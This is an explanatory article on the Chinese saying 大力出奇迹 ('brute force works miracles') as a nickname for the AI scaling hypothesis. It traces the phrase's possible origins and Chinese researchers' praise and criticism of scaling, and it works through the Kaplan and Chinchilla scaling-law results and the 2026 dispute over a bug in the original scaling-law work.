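# "Brute force works miracles" (大力出奇迹): a Chinese phrase for the scaling hypothesis

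## What does 大力出奇迹 mean, and where does it come from?

大力出奇迹 (dàlì chū qíjì) is a Chinese colloquial saying, literally "great force produces miracles". In China's AI industry and research, it refers to the idea that larger models, more data and more computing power make better AI. English-speaking researchers call the strong version of this idea the scaling hypothesis. The Chinese phrase is less formal, blunter and funnier, and it can be a compliment or a sneer depending on the speaker.

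The phrase is funny because it puts brute force where a proverb would put a virtue. Chinese has a stock of five-character sayings built around the verb 出, "to bring forth", such as 严师出高徒 (a strict teacher produces fine pupils) and 实践出真知 (practice produces true knowledge). Both credit a good result to a virtue, but 大力 mostly means physical strength. Jyut Dictionary, an online dictionary of Cantonese and Mandarin, lists "energetically", "vigorously" and "having great strength" among its senses, and illustrates the last with a man who can carry four bags of rice by himself. The saying means roughly that if you push hard enough, something astonishing comes out. Someone who uses it concedes that the method worked and hints that it wasn't clever.

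English has no settled equivalent. Following the first dictionary sense gives something like "vigorously produce miracles", which is unidiomatic. "Brute force works miracles" reads better and keeps the hint of crudeness, but it adds the word "brute", which the Chinese lacks. Similar wording appears in English without any sign that it translates the phrase. Caixin's *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary of 12 May, says "the brute-force era of artificial intelligence" is hitting a wall. Two months later, ITBear's *AI“大力出奇迹”时代* (2026) used the Chinese phrase in its headline to name an era, "AI's 'brute force works miracles' era", and announced a shift from adding parameters to "intelligent allocation" (智能配置).

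### What has to get bigger

A language model is a very large mathematical function that continues text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The model takes in text as tokens, which *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines as words or parts of words. At each step of training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program compares these with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

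OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. It had ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of its predecessor, according to Yang Xiaofan's (杨晓凡, 2019) article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, *一个续写故事达到人类水平的AI,OpenAI大规模无监督语言模型GPT-2*. OpenAI followed it in May 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for one day, so the total is about 3 × 10²³ operations.

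The saying doesn't specify which of these quantities is the 大力, and writers interpret it differently. In ITBear's headline, it is the growth of parameters. TMTPost's *从数参数到算算力*, a 22 August 2026 article on the views of Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who founded the model company Zhipu, emphasizes compute instead. According to the article, parameters only store knowledge, and FLOPs determine intelligence.

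A scaling law quantifies the relation between a model's size and its quality. Researchers train a series of models of different sizes, measure how badly each one predicts text, and fit a curve through the results. They can then extend the curve to predict the performance of a model that nobody has built yet. A lecturer for MIT OpenCourseWare asks how a model will behave if he doubles his compute or the model's size. The best-known version for language models is in OpenAI's January 2020 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The Chinese term is 规模法则, though many Chinese writers use the English "Scaling Law". The word "law" overstates how firm the relation is. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a July 2026 article about a reported error in the 2020 paper, treats such a curve as an empirical fit and contrasts it with Newton's laws of motion.

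The curve predicts a model's error, or "loss". Gwern calculated that GPT-3's loss was about 1.73, and that a model with a thousand times the training compute would reach about 1.24. The forecast is definite, but the number has no obvious meaning outside the laboratory. Gwern's answer in 2020 was "I don't know" when it came to what such a model would learn to do.

Adherents of the scaling hypothesis are betting on that unknown when they hold that making models, data and compute larger is enough, or nearly enough, to reach much more capable AI. Someone can accept every published scaling law and still reject the hypothesis, for instance because they expect lower loss to stop bringing useful new abilities. 大力出奇迹 belongs with the hypothesis rather than the scaling laws, because a fitted curve doesn't include a miracle. The Wallstreetcn article comes close to the slogan when it summarizes, with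 some sarcasm, the lesson developers took from OpenAI's paper, which is that if the model is big enough, 神迹就会发生 ("a miracle will happen").

### Where the phrase comes from

The origin of 大力出奇迹 is unknown. It may simply be internet slang, which rarely has a dated first use. Two stories give a more specific origin, and each has something in its favour.

One possible origin of the phrase is programming contests. Chinese contestants use 暴力 (bàolì), the ordinary word for "violence", to mean brute force, or trying every case. Suppose a problem asks which two of a thousand numbers add up to a given total. An elegant program sorts the list first and finds the pair quickly. A brute-force program tests all 499,500 pairs, and if it finishes within the time limit, it scores just as well. Moegirlpedia, a Chinese wiki of internet and fan culture, records a rhyme in which contestants admit to a lazy trick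 for each branch of the subject. The trick for computational geometry is 瞎暴力, "blind brute force". Contestants reportedly also have a saying, 暴力出奇迹, "brute force produces miracles", which differs from the AI slogan by a single character. But the rhyme doesn't mention miracles, and no dated text shows which saying came first.

The meaning would also have had to shift as the phrase moved from contests to AI. A contestant who tries every case is certain to find the answer, given enough time. Training a large model adjusts parameters step by step instead of trying every case, with no guarantee of where they will end up. "Brute force" in the AI sense therefore means little more than using a lot of hardware to run a simple method.

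In the other story, 大力出奇迹 was a management motto at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and the company named its education brand, Dali Education (大力教育), after it. The motto certainly fits ByteDance's plans for education. According to ByteDance, the head of its education business, Chen Lin, promised in a speech on 16 July 2020 to spend hugely for three years without expecting a profit even in the third. Chen said the company would keep innovating in education with 大力度、大投入 ("great force, great investment"), and named strategic resolve and organisational culture as its biggest advantages in the field, ahead of technology, products and user traffic.

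The brand came later that year. Song reported in *ByteDance debuts new brand to reignite its education business* that it was to cover all of the company's existing education businesses. The South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance consolidates education products under new Dali brand* counts at least nine education products since 2018 and translates Dali as "great strength". All this makes the story believable but doesn't confirm it, because 大力 is a common word and a company could choose it for a brand without any slogan in mind. No dated ByteDance text ties the name to 大力出奇迹 or shows the phrase in use as a motto.

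For AI, dated Chinese texts have the idea well before they have the words. On 16 February 2019 Yang opened the report on GPT-2 with the remark that the contest over model size was still going on (模型大小的比拼还在继续). Two days later Elecfans' *史上最强通用NLP模型诞生* (2019) drew the moral that anyone with extraordinary amounts of data and computing power could achieve 以往无法想象的事情, "things that were once unimaginable". That is 大力出奇迹 in all but name. (The writer got carried away with the numbers as well, and had GPT-2's parameters and data growing by more than ten orders of magnitude, where Yang has a factor of ten.)

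Of the texts that bear on the origin, the first to contain the exact phrase is much later. It is *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考*, an article by the computer scientist Li Guojie (李国杰, 2025) that the journal 科技导报 received on 3 February 2025. Li writes that the scaling law is 俗称“大力出奇迹”, "commonly known as 'brute force works miracles'". Writers use 俗称 for names that readers already know, so the phrase must have been familiar in AI circles by then, though for how long is an open question. This can't be anywhere near its first use.

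### 暴力美学, the aesthetics of brute force

A related but loftier phrase is 暴力美学 (bàolì měixué). 美学 means "aesthetics", and 暴力 can mean either "violence" or "brute force". The term is usually said to come from film criticism, where it means "the aesthetics of violence" and describes bloodshed staged so gracefully that the audience enjoys the choreography. Applied to AI, it becomes a pun, "the aesthetics of brute force", for the appeal of aプlain method made overwhelming by the amount of computation behind it.

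GPT-3 would have fit the description. Its design dated from early 2018 and was uniform throughout, and it was trained only to predict the next token of internet text, which Gwern called "the dumbest way possible". People who say 大力出奇迹 about such a system are talking about the result, while people who say 暴力美学 are judging the style and see the lack of ingenuity as part of the appeal.

Its history is even less certain than the slogan's. The derivation from film criticism is plausible, but no dated text supports it. Hearsay links the term to GPT-3, ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but no dated Chinese source supports any of the three links, so we can't tell which model prompted the joke or who made it first.

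### Two essays with a similar message

English has no equivalent as short as 大力出奇迹, but two essays express much of the same idea, and both claim more than the slogan does.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and reward), published "The Bitter Lesson" on 13 March 2019, a month after GPT-2. In Li's Chinese paraphrase, researchers repeatedly tried to raise performance through ingenious engineering and lost each time to the crude remedy of adding computing power; in AI, general methods always win. This goes further than 大力出奇迹, which leaves open that cleverness can also produce miracles, perhaps with less compute. Sutton's reading of the history rules that out, which is why the lesson is bitter. His lesson also covers only general methods, so it doesn't promise that adding compute to a narrow, hand-built method will work. Li adds that Sutton has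 since qualified the enthusiasm for scale, saying that it does improve models but that abilities such as continual learning and adapting to an environment are hard to reach by adding compute alone.

Gwern's essay, written in response to GPT-3, goes further and offers a mechanism. A model learns to predict English one character at a time, and its error is measured in bits. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits per character. Learning that "e" is more frequent than "z" reduces this to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People doing the same task reach roughly 0.7. The model exhausts the easy regularities long before that point, and what remains are cases like whether ice cream in a freezer will melt or freeze, where a good guess takes some knowledge of the world. A model trained to keep improving its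 predictions must therefore eventually learn to reason, because no easier way to reduce its error is left.

Size matters to this argument because small networks can rely on shortcuts. A network can memorise thousands of sums in the space it would need for the general rule of addition. With enough varied examples, the memorised table becomes far too large, and the rule is the more compact solution. Gwern admits that the argument seemed too much like a magic trick before GPT-3. The approach might have needed more text than exists, or models far too large to build.

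The essay also distinguishes a strong scaling hypothesis from a weak one. Under the strong hypothesis, researchers need a single architecture that scales, and more sophisticated behaviour then emerges as the networks get larger. Under the weak one, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, scale is necessary, but people must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, much as if they were rebuilding a brain. Researchers who hold either view could use the slogan 大力出奇迹, since it doesn't distinguish between them.

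In 2020, Gwern called Chinese AI companies "a question mark". They seemed interested in general AI and had little of the reflexive Western hostility to the idea. Baidu researchers had also published an early scaling paper in 2017, before OpenAI's. But Gwern thought money for surveillance and online shopping was so plentiful that other kinds of AI research were neglected.

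## Who says it about AI, and is it praise or criticism?

Chinese founders and researchers have often praised scaling in public, but in sources with known dates they use other words. The exact phrase 大力出奇迹 comes mostly from journalists and one senior computer scientist, who use it as a nickname for the scaling law or as a claim to dispute. Its use in a Chinese text about AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the writer is enthusiastic about scaling.

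### Enthusiasm without the slogan

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源), a non-profit research institute, came close to the slogan in 2021. On 1 June it unveiled WuDao 2.0 (悟道2.0), a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and 150 billion more than the previous record holder, Google's Switch Transformer. Hua Ling (华凌, 2021), in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, reported that BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, called "large models plus large computing power" (大模型+大算力) "a feasible path" (一条可行路径) to general AI. Zhang compared large models to power stations that burn data as fuel and supply intelligence to every application.

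This is praise for size, but it is more guarded than the slogan, because "a feasible path" implies there may be others. Tang Jie, then BAAI's vice-president for academic affairs, presented WuDao 2.0 as 大而聪明, "big and clever", crediting the model with cleverness as well as the size that the slogan praises.

The parameter count also overstates how much more computation WuDao used than GPT-3, which had a tenth as many parameters. WuDao's developers used their own software, FastMoE, to build it as a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the parameters for each token. GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every token.

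Yang Zhilin, founder of the model company Moonshot AI, went further in an interview that the Chinese account Overseas Unicorn published on 21 February 2024, translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. Yang concluded from 70 to 80 years of AI research that "the only thing that actually works is the scaling law", which is nearly Sutton's bitter lesson. Yang put the best models of the day at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, roughly 30 to 300 times GPT-3's training compute, and expected the figure to keep growing. But Yang also called computing power "a necessary condition", one of several "production factors", and said that changing the others can get more out of the same computing power.

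Later in 2024 GPT-5 was still unreleased, and people in the industry wondered whether scaling had hit a ceiling. Yang answered that the scaling law still held but that the thing being scaled had changed, according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* (2024). In July of that year Jiang Daxin, founder of the Shanghai start-up StepFun, also put faith in scaling laws, as Wency Chen (2024) reported in *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says start-up founder*. Export controls had by then curtailed China's access to advanced chips, which made it expensive for a Chinese founder to act on that belief.

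No dated text has turned up in which a founder uses 大力出奇迹 as praise, whether at these companies, Zhipu or ByteDance, where the story about the motto remains unconfirmed. Tone may be part of the reason, since someone raising money has an obvious motive to speak of a "law" rather than joke about brute strength. People who make the joke on a conference stage also often leave no written record of it.

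### A nickname for the scaling law

Neutral uses are easier to document. In February 2025 Li Guojie wrote that the scaling law was "commonly known as" 大力出奇迹. The news site Phoenix (凤凰网) used the phrase the same way in *杨红霞：Scaling Law未失效，互联网公开数据已耗尽致讨论减少* (2026), its report on a finance forum in Guangzhou on 16 September 2026. The reporter asked why people so rarely mention "the scaling law, which the industry regards as AI's 'brute force works miracles'" (被业界视为AI“大力出奇迹”的Scaling Law). The wording is neither approving nor mocking.

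凤凰网 gave the article two contradictory headlines. In the page's metadata title, the scaling law is still valid (未失效), but the headline above the text is 为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？ ("Why has 'AI brute force works miracles' stopped working?"). The speaker, Yang Hongxia of Hong Kong Polytechnic University, had said that the law still worked, and in the quoted remarks called it 规模定律, "the law of scale". So the slogan came from the newsroom, and the second headline presented a defence of scaling as an explanation of its failure. ITBear's headline two months earlier had done much the same.

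### The case of Huang Tiejun

Second-hand accounts attribute the phrase to Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), a computer scientist at Peking University and a former president of BAAI. The attribution is unconfirmed because no dated Chinese text has been found in which Huang uses it. Without one, it is unclear whether Huang would have meant the phrase as praise.

Huang's documented views could fit either praise or criticism. In their January 2025 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Hannas and colleagues report that Huang expects the scaling laws to continue to hold. But he names large models as only one of three paths to general AI. The others are embodied models, which learn by trial and reward while acting in an environment, and brain emulation, in which BAAI has a major stake.

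Huang calls what large models do 基于大数据的静态涌现, "static emergence based on big data". "Emergence" means that abilities appear that nobody built in, and it is "static" because they come from a fixed collection of data. An embodied system can produce new abilities by interacting with its surroundings, and a brain-inspired one depends on complex dynamics that change over time. Huang thinks general AI requires combining all three, so more scaling would still bring results but would not be enough on its own.

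Huang held a version of this view long before GPT-3. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article in which Huang argued that nothing fundamental prevents people from building a "superbrain" by approximating the human brain, physically or in simulation. Huang expected several trends to help, including the accumulation of training data. In 2023 Huang also signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. People signed it for various reasons, but Huang's signature suggests that Huang still expected significant gains from larger models.

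### Credit for the wrong cause

Li Guojie, who treated the slogan as a plain nickname in 2025, had criticized it a year earlier. In the abstract of *大数据与计算模型* ("Big data and computing models"), published in the first 2024 issue of the journal 大数据, Li wrote that the success of AI was in essence 不是大算力“出奇迹”，而是改变了计算模型 ("not large computing power 'working miracles' but a changed model of computation"). Li's wording replaces 大力 in the saying with 大算力 ("large computing power"). Readers would miss the allusion if they didn't know the original, so Li must have expected them to know it by early 2024.

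Li presents two models of computation, the Turing model and the neural network, as historic competitors. Under the Turing model, a programmer writes the steps and the machine carries them out. Training a neural network leaves the steps implicit in its parameter values, without anyone writing them. Any neural network still runs on an ordinary computer, so the contrast is about how a machine gets its method, not what it could compute in principle.

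Li also describes a large model as essentially compression (压缩). A program that predicts text well can store that text in fewer bits, because it only has to record where its predictions were wrong. Gwern measured a model's error in bits per character, which is also the compressed file's size for each character of text. On this account, a model's intelligence lies in the regularities it has found, and finding them takes computing power.

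Li is right that brute force needs a suitable method. A faster computer running hand-written grammar rules would have produced the same poor translations faster. But a changed model of computation can't explain the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were neural networks of much the same design, trained on the same task. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters and could do far more. Neural networks also date back to the 1950s and lagged behind other methods for much of the time since. The change of model explains why extra compute helps, but not why AI improved so much in the years when companies bought so much of it. Li's objection therefore weakens the slogan as a history of AI, but mostly leaves intact its prediction that more compute will improve AI.

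### Zhu Songchun's argument against scale

Zhu Songchun (朱松纯, or Song-Chun Zhu) criticises the forecast. He is a computer-vision researcher who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles, and directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which is separate from BAAI. In an interview of 12 January 2025, which Yuan (2025) summarised in *Song-Chun Zhu*, Zhu called it a misconception that general AI is simply "big data + big compute + large models" and that only compute matters.

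The argument starts from Zhu's definition of general AI, which must be able to complete unlimited tasks instead of a predefined set. It must also notice for itself what needs doing, which Zhu expresses with the idiom 眼里有活儿, used to describe a helper who sees the work without being told. Finally, it must make decisions based on its own values instead of being driven passively by data.

Critics in China describe large language models as "big data, small task" (大数据,小任务), because the models train on trillions of tokens to do one narrow job, predicting the next token. Zhu instead wants "small data, big tasks", meaning agents that have goals and learn to achieve them from few examples. Adding parameters makes a model better at the job its designers chose, but in Zhu's view it doesn't give the model the ability to find its own tasks or a reason to do them. Zhu compares China's progress with large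 models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. According to Hannas and colleagues, Zhu also says that large models are impossible to interpret, may leak data, and lack a cognitive architecture, causal reasoning and mathematical reasoning.

Zhu also made a political argument, telling Yuan that an American narrative presents data, compute and chips as barriers no other country can cross. Zhu said this narrative raises American technology companies' share prices and weakens confidence in other countries. Chinese companies that accepted it spent 2023 in a "Battle of the Hundred Models", rushing out imitations and wasting resources. A country short of advanced chips has good reason to hope Zhu is right, but that isn't evidence for or against the argument.

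Parts of the argument are weaker than they look. Opacity and data leaks are reasons to distrust a system, but they don't show that it lacks general intelligence (human brains are hard to interpret too). The conclusion also depends heavily on the definition of general intelligence. Hannas and colleagues define general AI by its skill across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and by that standard a system with no values of its own could qualify. The "small task" may not be small, either. If Gwern is right, a model can't keep improving its predictions of human text without learning about the world the text describes, including cause and effect. Zhu and the believers in scale disagree mainly about whether prediction requires that much learning, and choosing a definition can't resolve that.

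Other researchers share Zhu's doubts. Li Wu, who directs a state laboratory for cognitive neuroscience at Beijing Normal University, warned that hyping large models and growing them from billions of parameters to hundreds of billions won't produce true intelligence. Hannas and colleagues also searched for research by Chinese authors on general AI and language models, kept 63 relevant papers, and highlighted 24 that address the models' shortcomings. The doubts therefore extend to published research, but these papers don't show how common they are, because the team chose the 24 as examples and researchers who work on a model's defects haven't necessarily given up on the model.

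Tang Jie, who has designed several of China's large models, says in the CSET study that the scaling law "still has a long way to go". Tang also thinks that scaling alone doesn't guarantee general AI, and that human-level AI would need models "embodied in the world". In Tang's view, such a machine needn't work the way a brain does, but studying the brain might suggest how to build it. This position is closer to what Gwern calls the weak scaling hypothesis than to the strong one. TMTPost reported that by August 2026 Tang's emphasis had moved towards compute.

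The unsigned Caixin commentary of May 2026, which says the "brute-force era" is hitting a wall, sides with Zhu. It opens by claiming that leading academics and companies are "quietly abandoning the scaling laws of the past". According to the AI-generated summary that Caixin attaches, the commentary cites Yann LeCun's complaint that language models have no model of the world to plan with, and Fei-Fei Li's that they lack physical perception. It then recommends BIGAI's design, CUV (cognition, utility, value), as the basis for China's next phase of growth in AI, and praises a Shanghai start-up incubator that BIGAI co-founded. The commentary is therefore closer to promotion of Zhu's programme than to independent evidence that scaling has run out.

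### What the mathematics of 2026 answers

Six months after the commentary, one item on Zhu's list became untenable. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result with further computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). In May, an internal OpenAI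 model had already disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified that proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026).

The claim that large models lack mathematical reasoning is no longer defensible. Claude could not have been reciting a solution from its training data, because nobody had found one in 167 years.

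The proof is weaker evidence that size alone was responsible. Claude differs from GPT-3 in more than its number of parameters. Since 2024 developers have also trained their models to reason at length, often by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, and mathematics supplies many such problems. This fits Yang Zhilin's remark that what is being scaled has changed. Levent Alpöge also guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Zhu's narrower claim, that nobody will reach general AI just by enlarging the models of 2024, could still be true.

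The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't address other parts of the critique. A mathematician guided the work, so it doesn't show that a machine can work out for itself what needs doing. Number theory doesn't test causal reasoning or require a body. And Claude had read vastly more text than any mathematician could, so its success isn't evidence that a machine can learn from little data.

Zhu's alternative is still unproven on these same points. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes its test bed, a "large-scale social simulator" that Zhu's colleagues are building in Wuhan. The simulator is meant to help officials govern and to give AI agents a simulated society to learn from. In March 2025 one of its developers described a virtual population of millions, but that size doesn't establish that an agent trained there learns more from fewer examples. An approach that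 uses little data can still need a lot of hardware. Wuhan planned for its computing centres to reach a combined 30 exaflops in 2025, or 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, enough at full speed to repeat the training of GPT-3 in about three hours.

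## Does the slogan describe scaling laws correctly?

The slogan is right that more compute makes language models better at predicting text. But each improvement is small and researchers can forecast it, so "miracles" would better describe the abilities that appear as prediction error falls. "Brute force" also leaves out the important decision of how to divide the compute between a larger model and more text.

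### Ten times the compute, 11% less error

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and fitted power laws to the results. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. For compute, the law is:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, and C₀ is a constant of about 3.1 × 10⁸. The formula applies when developers have plenty of text and choose the best model size for the compute they have.

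Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Another tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains. A developer needs 2^20 times the compute, slightly more than a million times, to halve the loss. For GPT-3, the formula gives a loss of about 1.76, close to Gwern's 1.73.

Some of the results do favour the slogan. Increasing model size, data and compute reliably lowered the loss, and these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Clever choices about the model's shape hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

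In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the improvement is reliable but very small for the amount of compute used. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow that fast. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, but in Ord's view they haven't made the required compute rise any less steeply with accuracy.

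Ord also looks at o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Its score on contest mathematics rose in a straight line on OpenAI's chart, but only because the compute axis was logarithmic. Each equal gain in accuracy required a multiple of the compute needed for the previous one. Ord considers this exponential growth in compute characteristic of brute force, which would make "brute force" the accurate half of the slogan.

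The millionfold figure makes scaling look worse than it is, though, because it counts loss that no model can remove. Loss can't fall to zero, since nobody can predict with certainty how a sentence will continue. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimates this limit at about 1.69 for its training text. A better measure of scaling is how quickly the avoidable loss, the part above that limit, shrinks. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives an exponent of −0.178 for that part, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute. That is still expensive, but companies have paid for increases of that size. GPT-3 used roughly 75 times as much compute as GPT-2.

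Part of the disagreement is about what "diminishing returns" means. Gwern wrote that GPT-3's growth had not run into them, while Ord sees extreme ones. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a note on Gwern's website, uses the term only for results worse than the known power law predicts. Ord uses it in the ordinary economic sense, where each extra unit of compute buys less than the one before. By that definition, returns were diminishing from the start, even while every new model matched the power law's prediction.

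### Where the surprises come from

A smooth fall in loss can coincide with a sudden gain in ability. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected tasks on which scores stayed near chance across several model sizes and then rose sharply. If abilities do appear this way, 奇迹 ("miracle") is a fair word, because nobody looking at the smaller models would have expected them.

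Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, will pass about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60%. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. With partial credit, the score would rise more gradually.

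The scoring argument shows that a sudden jump needn't involve any sudden change inside the model, but not that the new ability is an illusion. The jump still matters to anyone using the model, because a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a computer program that almost runs.

Abilities are also hard to forecast. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* reports that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined scaling on 46 tasks and found the expected pattern on only 39% of them. On the others, performance was noisy, changed direction or got worse with scale. The article questions the 39%, because reasonable people may disagree about which graphs look predictable, but task scores are much harder to forecast than loss either way.

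A small drop in loss can bring a large gain in ability, which weakens Ord's case against scaling because people pay for ability, not for lower loss. By the 2020 formula, GPT-3's extra compute should have reduced the loss by only about 19% compared with GPT-2, yet GPT-3 was obviously more capable. Ord accepts that practical and financial benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* makes a similar point about the compute used to answer questions. A $100,000 query could be worth the money if it solved a research problem that a $100 query couldn't, though the writer was unsure whether such thresholds exist. They are plausible in mathematics, where a single wrong step invalidates a proof.

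In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) offers another partial reply to Ord. Lu reads the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", an abstract amount of work that leaves out many details of how machines do it. If so, better chips and software can lower the cost of reaching a given level of quality without changing the curve, though costs still rise steeply with quality.

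### The same compute, spent differently

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, doubling the number of parameters therefore means halving the number of training tokens. The slogan doesn't help a developer choose between a larger model and more training text.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27, so a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times the text. This seems at odds with their finding that doubling the data reduces loss slightly more than doubling the parameters does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model learns more from each token, so it reaches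 a given loss with less text and fewer training steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested the rule with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. Small models with a lot of text and large models with little text both did badly. The best size lay in between, and they tracked how it changed as the budget grew. They found with this method and two others that N and D should both grow roughly as C^0.5. With 100 times the compute, a developer should make the model ten times larger and use ten times the text.

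DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Their formula shows why the trade was worthwhile:

L = 1.693 + 406.4 / N^0.339 + 410.7 / D^0.285

The first term is the unavoidable loss. The second is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Putting the two models into the formula gives:

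| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Loss from too few parameters | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Loss from too little text | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Total loss | 1.967 | 1.920 |

Gopher was trained on too little text for its size, and making it larger would barely have helped. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 2% lower than Gopher's, but it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in ability. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it had a quarter as many parameters.

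The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found a problem with how Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula. With the corrected constants that Pearce and Song list, the gap between the two models shrinks to about 0.03, but Gopher's main problem is still that it was trained on too little text. The correction also makes the formula agree more closely with the other two methods.

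TMTPost reported that Tang Jie advised judging models by FLOPs instead of parameters. This solves only part of the problem. It would stop people from ranking Gopher above Chinchilla because Gopher is larger, but it would rate the two as equals even though Chinchilla was better.

### Did a bug waste "a trillion" in compute?

In July 2026 this technical disagreement became a popular scandal in China. Wallstreetcn republished an article by the AI news outlet 新智元 with the headline claim 万亿算力全白烧, "a trillion in computing power, all burned for nothing". According to the article, OpenAI's mistaken formula was the reason "the AI industry entered the age of 'brute force works miracles'" (AI行业进入了「大力出奇迹」的时代). The article uses the phrase to criticize the habit of enlarging models without giving them enough text.

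The article drew on *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, a blog post by Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimising large models at OpenAI. By Wallstreetcn's account, Almeida says the original scaling law was wrong because of a bug in how OpenAI set its test models' learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. OpenAI trained the models for the same length, about 130 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end. Progress slowed as the rate fell, and researchers could mistake the flattening curve for a sign that a model had nothing more to learn from extra text.

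Hoffmann and colleagues had already made Almeida's complaint in 2022, when they criticised the fixed training length and schedule. *Scaling laws*, a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, also described the 2020 laws as flawed for this reason. Almeida admits missing the problem while at OpenAI and asks for a corrective note on the paper, according to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, a rebuttal posted on a personal website that July.

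The article turned this into a story of deceit, with a section on the "three moves" by which OpenAI had fooled the world's AI researchers. It also claimed that a French model could reach a certain level of grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than an English one. The rebuttal traced that claim to a reader's comment under Almeida's post. The only peer-reviewed comparison the rebuttal found, published in 2022, suggests the opposite.

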